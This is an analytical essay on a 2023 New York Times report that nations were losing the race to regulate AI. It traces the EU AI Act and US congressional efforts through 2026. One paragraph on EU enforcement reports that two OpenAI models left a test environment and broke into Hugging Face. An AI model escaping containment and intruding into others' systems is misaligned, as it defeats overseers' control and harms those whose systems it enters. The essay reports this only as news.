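# Satariano and Kang's 2023 report that nations were losing the race to regulate AI

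## What did the December 2023 article report and argue?

*How Nations Are Losing a Global Race to Tackle A.I.'s Harms* is a news article by Adam Satariano and Cecilia Kang, which The New York Times published on 6 December 2023. The reporters wrote that artificial intelligence (AI) was advancing faster than governments could make rules for it. Scholars of law and technology use the term "pacing problem" for the general claim that technology changes faster than the law can follow. Satariano and Kang applied that claim to AI a year after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, and they took most of their evidence from Brussels and Washington.

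### The reporters and the occasion

Satariano covers European technology from The New York Times's London bureau, according to the media database Prowly. In December 2020, The Japan Times carried his report on Big Tech's lobbying of the European Union (EU). According to her profile at IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Kang is a national technology correspondent who joined The New York Times in 2015 and wrote *An Ugly Truth*, a book about Facebook, with her colleague Sheera Frenkel. Georgetown University's McCourt School of Public Policy says she focuses on the race to dominate AI and the technology companies' campaign "to stave off regulations".

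Kang and Satariano had already made part of this case in March 2023, when *As A.I. Booms, Lawmakers Struggle to Understand the Technology* reported that two members of Congress were warning about AI while few of their colleagues acted. One of the two, Representative Ted Lieu of California, appears again in the December article. The new material was about Europe and included a deadline.

Negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's national governments were trying to finish the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. They had met on 24 October without reaching a deal and scheduled what they hoped would be the last round for 6 December, as Agence Europe reported in *Despite progress on foundation models*. Failure would have pushed the talks into 2024 and perhaps past the European elections that June, The Christian Science Monitor explained in *EU leaders in a race against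 time*. Satariano and Kang's article came out as the session began. The session took 37 hours, according to Breton (2023), *Statement by Commissioner Breton*, and ended in a deal on 8 December. Satariano and Kang were therefore describing a bill that could still have collapsed, which explains some of their pessimism about Brussels.

News Sniffer, a website that tracks edits to news stories, logged five changes to the article after publication, the last of them five days after the fourth. In one revised version, an agreement was still expected "as soon as Wednesday". The Indian newspaper Deccan Herald reprinted a slightly shorter version that left out a statement by the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and a remark about China by Jack Clark, a founder of the AI company Anthropic.

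The article probably belonged to a series on AI that the Times ran that week, though the evidence is indirect. In the Times newsletter of 8 December, *The Race to Dominate A.I*, Weise and Metz (2023) credited the series to themselves, Mike Isaac and Nico Grant, and included Satariano and Kang's findings in their account of what the Times had learned. The same four reporters wrote *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023), about how the AI companies came to compete. A blog's copy of that article's opening lists Satariano and Kang's headline with it.

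### Where regulation stood in December 2023

The European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft set duties according to how an AI system was used, with stricter duties for more dangerous uses. *Five Ways A.I. Could Be Regulated* (2023), a companion piece the Times published the same day, explained the draft's four levels of risk. Uses with unacceptable risk, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, would be illegal. High-risk systems, including software for hiring, school admissions and policing, would have to meet safety requirements before deployment. Limited-risk tools, such as deepfake generators, would need a notice telling viewers that the content was AI-generated. Spam filters and video games were classed as minimal risk. Violators could be fined up to 6 percent of their global sales.

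General-purpose AI models, which learn from enormous collections of text and images, fit this scheme badly. A company can build a chatbot, a coding assistant or a hiring tool on the same model, so a law that sorts AI by use has no obvious level for it. The 2021 draft did not mention the type of AI behind ChatGPT. Whether and how to regulate these models was one of the main disputes still open on 6 December.

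The deal reached two days later set separate rules for general-purpose models. According to the European Parliament's press release, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, developers of all such models would have to draw up technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law and publish a detailed summary of their training material. Developers of the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk", would also have to evaluate the model, test it against attacks, reduce the risks they found, protect it against intrusion and report serious incidents to the Commission. The top fine rose to €35 million or 7 percent of global turnover.

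The United States had nothing comparable. President Joe Biden had signed an executive order in October 2023, which Satariano and Kang described as dealing with AI's national security effects. OODA Loop, a security and technology news site, quoted the order's broader purpose of promoting "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. Members of Congress had introduced AI bills, but none had passed. One idea was to create an agency, modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, that would license new AI systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported it, while Google preferred oversight centred on an existing standards institute that had no regulatory powers. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, had promised a comprehensive bill, possibly in 2024. Until then, the main federal check on the companies was the voluntary safety commitments they had made to the White House in July.

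Satariano and Kang covered the other countries in a few lines. Britain considered its existing laws adequate. Japan was drafting nonbinding guidelines, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were putting government money into AI research. They wrote that China had "imposed restrictions on certain types of A.I." but said nothing more about Chinese rules.

The Times gave Chinese regulators a full paragraph in the companion piece, reporting that they had moved "swiftly" since 2021 with rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI, which produces text or images. The rules barred recommendation algorithms from price discrimination and required AI makers to label synthetic content. The Times also called the generative AI rules a draft, which was out of date. Devex's *The race to lead on AI risks sidelining human rights* noted that China's rules had taken effect in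 August 2023.

### The argument

Satariano and Kang attributed the scattered responses to a "fundamental mismatch" in which AI systems advance too rapidly and unpredictably for lawmakers and regulators to keep pace. Their main evidence is the European timeline. ChatGPT appeared 19 months after the Commission published its draft, and they expected the law to take at least 18 months to apply once it passed, which they called "a lifetime in A.I. development". On that timeline, the law would apply more than four years after the draft was published.

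Rapid change and unpredictable change are different difficulties, but the reporters treated them as one. A parliament that worked twice as fast could cope better with rapid change, but it would be no better at writing rules for abilities that nobody foresees. Matt Clifford, an adviser to the British prime minister, was speaking of this harder problem when he told the reporters that even the creators of these systems do not know what the systems will be able to do. The remedy for unpredictable change is a law that officials can adjust later, or one that does not depend on a list of known uses.

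Satariano and Kang argued that three further conditions widen the gap: governments know too little about AI, their bureaucracies are "labyrinthine", and officials fear that too many rules would limit the technology's benefits. On knowledge, they quoted Lieu, who said of himself and his fellow legislators, "We're not experts." On fear, they could point to France, Germany and Italy, whose governments had come out against strict regulation of general-purpose models by October 2023 to protect domestic start-ups. Their evidence on bureaucracy was the weakest. They recounted the committees and hearings behind the European draft, but named no procedure that delayed it and no step that a faster process could have skipped.

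A shortage of knowledge may explain Congress's record on AI better than the European Commission's. Satariano and Kang report that EU lawmakers had taken advice from thousands of experts over three years, and that one of the Commission's advisers had warned that the draft's list of high-risk uses would miss most AI systems. The EU had expertise available but did not act on all of it.

The opposition of France, Germany and Italy raises a similar doubt about the "mismatch". A government that chooses not to regulate because it wants its own companies to grow might make the same choice if AI developed slowly. The reporters listed the fear of holding back domestic companies as worsening the gap in speed, but it could as easily be a separate reason not to regulate, and for some governments the larger one.

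Satariano and Kang wrote that the lack of rules left Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to police themselves while they raced to build and sell advanced systems. Many companies preferred nonbinding codes of conduct and lobbied to soften proposed rules. They also set governments against one another, with industry groups warning Europeans that regulation would leave them behind the United States and technology companies telling Washington that China might pull ahead.

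The reporters showed a feedback loop without spelling it out. Lawmakers who did not understand AI asked its makers, who had an interest in light rules, to explain it and help write the rules. Light rules, or none, then left the companies with even more of the expertise and initiative. If that is right, lobbying is both a cause and a consequence of the lack of regulation, and regulation would still lag even if technical progress paused.

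### Who speaks in the article, and what it leaves out

The article quotes about a dozen named people. Those who speak for governments are Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's head of digital policy; Raimondo; Clifford; and Rajeev Chandrasekhar, India's technology minister. The legislators are Lieu and two members of the European Parliament, Svenja Hahn and Dragos Tudorache, who both worked on the AI Act. Clark and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, speak for the companies. The others are a legal scholar, a computer scientist and a think-tank researcher. Most of these people took part in the events they describe, so they are well informed but also have reputations to protect. The article quotes no Chinese official and nobody from a consumer group, trade union or civil liberties organisation. Its account of a sharp exchange between American and European officials at a meeting in Sweden relies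 on one unnamed attendee.

Satariano and Kang proposed no remedy. The closest they came was a warning, attributed to "some officials", that governments might fall further behind "without united action soon". Such restraint is normal in a news report, but it means readers cannot tell whether the two reporters thought governments should pass laws faster, hire more engineers, restrict lobbying or slow the companies down.

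The article's brief treatment of China matters more, because China is the hardest case for the thesis. Its regulators faced the same technology moving at the same speed, and they had binding rules for generative AI in force within nine months of ChatGPT's release. Saying so little about this makes the article's argument about speed look stronger than it is. A defender of the thesis could answer that the rules were largely about controlling speech, and the Times itself reported that many people saw the requirement for "true and accurate" output as an attempt at censorship. But that answer concerns the aims of the rules, not how quickly they came into force.

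Satariano and Kang judged that there had been little international progress. They mentioned a voluntary code from the Group of 7 wealthy democracies, but left out the Council of Europe's work on a first AI treaty, which Devex described, and the November agreement between Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to begin talks on military AI, which OODA Loop reported. Neither had produced a binding rule by then, so the judgement was defensible, but more diplomacy was under way than their readers would have gathered.

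The article's largest gap is that Satariano and Kang never defined "losing", the word in its headline. It could mean that laws arrive after the products they govern, that laws in force miss the important systems, or that AI is doing damage which better rules would have prevented. The headline also mentions "harms", which suggests the third meaning. Yet the harms in the article are mostly worries about lost jobs, disinformation and machines that develop an intelligence of their own, and the reporters measured none of them. They documented that laws were late and their coverage incomplete. They also wrote that nations had "moved swiftly" to tackle AI's perils, so in their sense governments were losing only because AI was moving faster.

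### Three claims that later events can test

Satariano and Kang argued that AI changes too fast for legislation to stay relevant. Andrea Renda, a researcher at the Center for European Policy Studies in Brussels, told them the AI Act's text risked ending up "prehistorical". The Act is the obvious test of the claim because it has a fixed text and a timetable. If the claim is right, the Act's rules should fit poorly with the systems on the market by the time they apply. The claim would be weaker if the rules covered new models without being rewritten, or if delays began with a political decision. Weise and Metz went further than Satariano and Kang, writing in their newsletter that lawmakers' proposals "quickly become obsolete".

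Satariano and Kang claim that legislators who do not understand AI rely on the companies that make it, and that the companies use that reliance to keep rules weak. If ignorance was the main obstacle, Congress should have begun to pass laws as its members learned more. If industry pressure was the main obstacle, well-informed legislators should still fail wherever large companies oppose a bill and succeed where the companies are indifferent or split. The events of 2023 don't show which was the main obstacle, because lawmakers were both new to the subject and heavily lobbied.

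Satariano and Kang claim that economic rivalry and distrust stop governments from making common rules, and that companies benefit from the split. Their evidence in December 2023 was that a transatlantic code of conduct had failed to appear and that an international summit in Britain had produced, in their words, "a deal to keep talking". Binding joint rules would count against the claim. The absence of such rules is weaker evidence for it than it looks, since governments may also write different rules because they want different things from AI. Better evidence would be a government that weakens or postpones its own law and names a competitor as the reason.

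## Did AI outrun Europe's law?

The AI Act began with a committee of 52 academics, computer scientists and lawyers, whom the European Commission brought to Brussels in mid-2018 to advise it on AI. At the time, people associated AI with driverless cars and facial recognition. Satariano and Kang reported this history in The New York Times with the help of Nathalie Smuha, the legal scholar who coordinated the group. Its members considered ethics guidelines, but they found gaps in the law and could not say what should happen if a company ignored the guidelines. Their 2019 report made 33 recommendations. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, made AI a priority, and a group of ten began drafting a law.

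In 2020 European policymakers decided to regulate the uses of AI and leave the underlying technology mostly alone. They had a good argument that a law about uses should age more slowly than a law about techniques, since a rule about hiring software, for example, stays relevant whatever technique the software uses. But the draft law's main duties depended on whether a system's "intended purpose" appeared in a list of high-risk uses. One adviser, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that this list would miss most AI systems and sent the Commission 20 pages of comments. The Commission could add uses later without a new law, but only within the areas already listed, so this power did not help with general-purpose models.

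### What governments had drafted before ChatGPT

Satariano and Kang wrote that ChatGPT "blindsided" EU policymakers. That fits the Commission's draft of April 2021, which did not mention general-purpose AI, but it fits the national governments less well, because they had taken up the subject a year before ChatGPT's release. These governments negotiate EU laws in the Council of the EU, which the article confuses with the European Council, the body of national leaders.

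The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a progress report dated 22 November, describes a new title on AI systems that "can be used for many different purposes". Slovenia, which then chaired the Council's meetings, wanted to keep such systems largely outside the law. According to Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), selling a general-purpose system would not in itself create any duties under the Slovenian text. The duties would fall on a company that gave the system a high-risk purpose. Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* identifies both gaps and improvements in that text.

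After taking over the chair, France reversed the approach on 13 May 2022. The Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022) defined general-purpose systems by functions that included translation and "question answering", a fair description of ChatGPT. If such a system might be used for a high-risk purpose, its developer would have to manage risks, check the training data, write technical documentation and meet standards of accuracy and security. The text exempted small and medium-sized companies. It also exempted any developer that ruled out all high-risk uses in its instructions, unless the developer had good reason to expect misuse.

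The Czech presidency then weakened the French text. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2022) reported that national ambassadors would consider the final compromise on 18 November 2022, 12 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* reported that the governments had agreed to let the Commission adapt the duties for general-purpose systems later, through an implementing act. An implementing act is a detailed measure that the Commission adopts under an existing law. When ministers approved the position on 6 December, the Council of the EU said that a consultation and an impact assessment would take place before the implementing act.

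"Blindsided" is therefore too strong for the governments, and Satariano and Kang half concede this when they mention that the governments "had just agreed" to regulate general-purpose models. The governments knew that one system could serve many purposes, but they wrote their texts mostly with a supplier in mind whose technology other companies would build into their own products, and they had put off deciding what that supplier must do. ChatGPT gave the public direct access to a general system before anyone had settled those obligations.

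### Was there a regulatory vacuum?

An Italian case from earlier in 2023 suggests that Satariano and Kang were wrong to write that the absence of rules had "left a vacuum" in which AI companies policed themselves. At the end of March, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority used the General Data Protection Regulation, an EU privacy law that had applied since 2018, to order OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had shown no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, and that nothing kept children off the service. OpenAI blocked access from Italy, then restored it in late April after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

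The authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and OpenAI contested the fine. The block is better evidence because it shows how quickly a regulator could act under a law not written for chatbots. But privacy rules gave the authority no power to make OpenAI test a model for dangerous abilities, so the vacuum was real for safety and much less so for personal data.

Legal scholars had debated whether law can keep up with technology long before ChatGPT. Gary Marchant, an American law professor, gave this "pacing problem" its best-known statement in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011). He argued that many laws assume technology stands still, and that legislatures, agencies and courts are becoming slower to adjust. Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, had already questioned the idea of a race between law and technology in *Recurring Dilemmas*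 (2007). She distinguished several problems that this idea treats as one. A new technology may call for a new rule, leave people unsure how an old rule applies, make an old rule cover too much or too little, or make it obsolete. Only some of these problems call for faster legislation. In her terms, the 2021 draft covered too little, while the question in Italy was how an old rule applied to a new product.

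### What came into force, and when

Because of ChatGPT, the article that governments had left unfinished became the hardest dispute of the negotiations. The European Parliament wanted separate duties for "foundation models", its term for large general-purpose models, and a Council of the EU note from the final talks shows this proposal alongside the governments' own. France, Germany and Italy still did not support the proposed compromise a week before the last session, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*.

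Ignorance of the technology does not easily explain France's position, since the French presidency had drafted duties for general-purpose systems 18 months earlier. The contrast does not prove that France changed its mind, because a presidency brokers compromises and does not speak only for its own government. But by late 2023 France had a promising AI company to protect. World Finance's *The global race for AI regulation* notes that the French start-up Mistral released a new model two days after negotiators struck their deal.

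The deal of 8 December 2023 kept binding duties for general-purpose models against the wishes of the three governments, and the final law gave these models their own chapter. Independent experts drafted a code of practice for the Commission that explains how developers can meet those duties. The code appeared in July 2025, about ten weeks after the law's deadline, but the duties began on 2 August as planned.

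In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament approved the amendment on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June (European Parliament and Council of the EU, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it took effect three days later, less than a week before most of the high-risk rules would have applied.

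| Rules | Start date in the 2024 law | Start date after the 2026 amendment | Months after the December 2023 article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged | 14 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | 20 |
| Fines for developers of those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | 32 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 | 36 |
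| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 48 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 56 |

Satariano and Kang expected the law to take "at least 18 months" to apply. The bans applied sooner than that, and the duties for general-purpose models applied two months after the 18-month mark. Two days after the article appeared, Satariano reported the deal for the Times and gave a range of 12 to 24 months for many of the provisions, which was a better forecast for both sets of rules. Both estimates were much too short for the high-risk rules, which were the core of the 2021 draft and will apply four years or more after the article.

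If a company lawfully sells at least one unit of a high-risk system before the rules start, it may keep selling that model without complying until it significantly changes the design. A later start date therefore gives companies more time to bring exempt systems to market.

The reporters also wrote that it was unclear how the EU would enforce the law. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that would carry out the evaluations had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

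A few days before those powers began, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The Act already required developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, so his complaint was more about enforcement than a missing rule.

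The AI Office, the Commission department in charge, sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). The Commission was slower than the Italian authority, which took four months, but this is still more oversight than companies policing themselves.

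### How far does AI move in 16 months?

The rules for the listed high-risk uses were delayed by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. If the trend lasts, time horizons will double nearly four and a half times during the delay, making those of the best models in December 2027 about 22 times as long as in August 2026.

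The multiple is sensitive to the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that doubling times moved by less than 10 percent in every variation tried. Yet a 10 percent change in either direction would put the 16-month increase anywhere from about 16-fold to 31-fold. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that METR's original data, for 2019 to 2025, showed a doubling about every seven months, which would give only a fivefold increase over 16 months. It also reports that METR had measured human working times for just 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest.

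The postponed rules will not necessarily be out of date, even though AI changes a great deal during the delay on any of these figures. The tasks mostly test software work, and models remain weaker where success is hard to check. METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The high-risk list on the European Commission's *AI Act* page includes software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. A biased program can treat applicants unfairly whatever its time horizon, so a duty to check its data for bias makes sense for both old and new programs.

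The comparison is worrying mainly because models that can work alone for longer may take over whole hiring or lending processes in which software now does one step. More people would then depend on systems that the high-risk rules don't yet govern. METR's figures can't show how many employers or banks will use models this way, or how much harm would follow.

### Why did the high-risk rules slip?

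The speed of AI only partly explains the trouble with Europe's law. The rules that legislators added to the AI Act in response to ChatGPT began to apply on schedule, while the postponed rules cover uses that the Commission had listed in 2021. Speed does explain why the first draft left out general-purpose models and why the final talks were so difficult. It also explains the new ban on sexual images, which legislators justified in the omnibus by "technological and societal developments" since they adopted the Act. The omnibus also showed that they could change the law quickly. It took eight months from proposal to publication, compared with 39 for the original Act, although a postponement is easier to negotiate than a new law.

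The official explanation for the delay is administrative. Harmonised standards turn the Act's general requirements into technical instructions, and the EU presumes that a company following them complies with the law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission asked two European standards bodies in May 2023 to deliver the standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By October 2026, one standard had appeared, on quality management, and the others were still in development.

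National governments were late too. They had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which office would be the single contact point for enforcement, but only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026, 高 reported. The pace of AI is a poor excuse for this delay, because governments can choose an office without predicting what the technology will do next. It is a better excuse for the standards bodies, which had to write precise instructions for a changing field, although the systems they were writing about had been on the Commission's list for years.

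Late standards do not fully explain the postponement either. Companies may comply without them, though at greater cost and with less certainty. The Commission let the duties for general-purpose models begin without standards, which it still had not requested by October 2026. It offered the code of practice as a substitute, though following the code does not bring the same legal presumption. Treating the two cases differently is defensible, because a few large companies build general-purpose models and can deal directly with the AI Office, while the high-risk rules reach many small businesses and national authorities. But someone still had to decide that missing standards justified a delay only for the high-risk rules.

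That decision came after heavy lobbying. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause on both the high-risk rules and the duties for general-purpose models. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that there would be no pause. In September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report warned that Europe was falling behind economically, called for a halt to the high-risk stage. The Commission proposed the delay two months later, while Washington was also attacking Europe's technology rules.

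The timing suggests that worries about growth influenced the Commission, but the companies did not get everything they asked for. The duties for general-purpose models stayed in place, and the omnibus added a ban and set out detailed powers for the AI Office to inspect and fine companies. Pressure probably worked where the Commission could justify concessions by pointing to the missing standards.

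The Commission argues that rules work better once companies have the means to follow them, and the omnibus states that the changes do not reduce the level of protection. That claim is hard to accept for the period of the delay, when people turned down by a hiring program will lack safeguards that the 2024 law promised them. Many civil society groups saw the changes as a surrender to large companies. In November 2025, 127 organisations called the Commission's wider package of digital changes the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. A year later, according to Uuk, campaigners were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement of the Act.

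The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, by contrast, argued in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the AI Act regulates too much and requires too much of high-risk systems. She wrote that the omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes while Brussels "bought (itself) more time". On this view, a faster legislature would only have produced the same unworkable rules sooner.

The Council's progress report of November 2021 gives Raposo some support. Governments were already complaining that parts of the high-risk chapter were vague, that small companies might be unable to afford the costs, and that the link with future standards needed more discussion. The report called the requirement for complete and error-free training data "almost impossible to meet in most scenarios". Legislators softened that requirement before they passed the Act, but the worries about costs and standards returned in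 the omnibus as reasons for delay. EU governments had raised those worries a year before ChatGPT was released, so it is difficult to blame the postponement mainly on the speed of AI.

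## Did inexperience and industry lobbying hold back Washington?

Satariano and Kang first attributed Washington's inaction to a lack of knowledge. Jack Clark, a founder of Anthropic, had offered Congress tutorials on AI for years, and usually a few aides came. After ChatGPT appeared, legislators packed his briefings and also wanted his views on rules, The New York Times reported. Ted Lieu, the congressman who said "We're not experts," invited Sam Altman of OpenAI to a dinner with more than 50 colleagues in May 2023. Altman met more than 100 members of Congress in the first half of that year.

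A briefing can easily turn into advocacy. In January 2023, Clark told members of Congress, "China is way better at this stuff than you imagine." This technical judgement also bore on whether Congress should risk slowing American companies down.

The article's lobbying figures are weaker evidence. Microsoft and Google together had 169 lobbyists, and the reporters wrote that "many" had discussed AI legislation with lawmakers or the White House in those six months. The total therefore reflects the size of two large lobbying operations that also dealt with taxes, antitrust and other issues. OpenAI had only three registered lobbyists, yet its chief executive met about a fifth of Congress.

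Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, brought Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other executives to a closed meeting with senators in September 2023 and said the companies knew the technology best. The senators also heard from labour and civil rights leaders. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, object to the secrecy. The two campaigners had written to Schumer in June 2023 to oppose off-the-record meetings, and they now call his choice a "consequential mistake". Their complaint is fair even if the companies persuaded nobody, because the public could not check what anyone told the senators.

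### The promises that companies drafted

Companies influenced the rules most directly by drafting the voluntary commitments of July 2023. After a White House meeting that May, officials asked Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to propose safety measures for themselves. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the commerce secretary returned his company's draft with instructions to promise more. Officials did bargain, but they started from the companies' proposals. One of the main promises was to use outside testers, which most of the companies already did.

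Seven companies signed the voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, eight more in September and Apple a year later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They searched documents the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 for evidence of each. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple lowest, with 13. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy a model, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero.

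A company could score zero on a commitment it had kept, because the researchers counted only public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reason to keep their security arrangements private. Apple signed only five months before the cut-off. High scores are also hard to interpret, because the method cannot separate what companies did because of the commitments from what they would have done anyway. Still, 17 months after the first companies signed, outsiders could confirm only about half of what the signatories had promised, and the White House had set up no way to check the rest.

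### What Congress has passed since 2023

Schumer's comprehensive bill never came. His meetings led to a bipartisan "roadmap" in May 2024, and a House task force made 89 recommendations that December. Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The voluntary commitments formally survived but gained no legal force.

The main AI law Congress has passed is narrow. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. It is the only enacted law in the *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (August 2026), a selective list by the law firm Steptoe. By then the Senate had passed a bill that would let victims of such images sue, and the House had passed a package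 on children's online safety that would make chatbots tell minors they are not human, but neither had become law.

For much of this period Republican leaders tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of Trump's tax and spending bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Republicans then tried to use the annual defence bill to preempt state AI laws, meaning to override them with federal law, but gave up that December, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. The same month Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some federal funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and six months later states were regulating AI more, according to the Associated Press's *Trump tried to block state AI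 regulations* (2026).

The most serious federal proposal came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the 269-page draft they released in June 2026. Developers of frontier models, the most capable at a given time, would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk if their yearly revenue exceeded $500 million. The draft defined that risk as a foreseeable danger of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. In return, states would lose the power to regulate AI model development for three years, though they could still regulate how people use the models. Trahan's office said the draft would move the states' auditing and whistleblower standards to the federal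 level.

Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum standards set by state laws into a maximum.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would require independent audits and incident reports and place heavier duties on larger developers. It would also set one national standard for transparency, auditing and catastrophic risk reporting (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, praised the bill's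 narrower preemption in a statement on Capitol Releases. The bill was still in committee in September.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. They plan bills on independent testing, companies' liability for harm and the electricity costs of data centres, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). But Trump has repeatedly rejected mandatory rules, and overriding his veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. Writing for the free-market Cato Institute, Londono sees the veto as a reason for Democrats to settle for light rules (*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, 2026). Democrats could also attach AI provisions to bills that Congress must pass each year, though Republicans tried to do this with preemption and failed.

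### Did Congress know too little?

Lieu's modesty gave a slightly misleading picture of Congress. He has a degree in computer science, and Obernolte, who led the House task force with him, has a master's degree in AI.

With members like these in the lead, some bills advanced, but according to the headline of *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Around the same time, the House passed a bill that would make state regulators consider charging data centres the full cost of new power. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) called a measure on AI's electricity costs "relatively toothless" and the only action Congress could plausibly take before the elections. Learning about AI seems to have helped members write bills, but it didn't get those bills to a vote.

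The states are an even better test, because their legislators faced the same technology with no obvious advantage in expertise. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of frontier-model rules, describes California's two attempts. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and commissioned a report from outside experts, which appeared in June 2025. Three months later, within a year of the veto, he signed SB 53, a lighter law that makes developers publish their safety plans. Congress had the same advice available, and its own task force had reported six months before California's experts did.

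New York's example is less clear. Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who wrote the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, has a master's degree in computer science and used to work for the software company Palantir. His expertise may have helped the bill pass, but the House had expert sponsors too, so a lack of them can't explain why New York has a frontier-model law and the federal government does not.

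Agencies also need expertise, and the federal record on this since 2023 is mixed. Biden's administration created an AI Safety Institute inside the Commerce Department and had hired more than 200 AI specialists across the government by mid-2024. In March 2025 Trump's administration closed 18F, a team of software specialists who built services for other agencies. It kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre had agreements to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, and in 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as CSIS reports. So the government can now examine more frontier models than in 2023, but only with the companies' agreement.

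By 2026 senators were complaining more about the Senate's pace than about their own understanding. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote in a November letter that the chamber was "acting too slowly" and suggested a select committee with the "power and resources" to keep up with AI (Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026)). He sent it to Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, who were competing to lead the Senate's Democrats. Van Hollen replied with a plan for a joint committee of both chambers, according to Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*. Such a committee could give members a source of advice other than the companies, but they would still need the votes to pass a law.

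### What did the industry's money buy?

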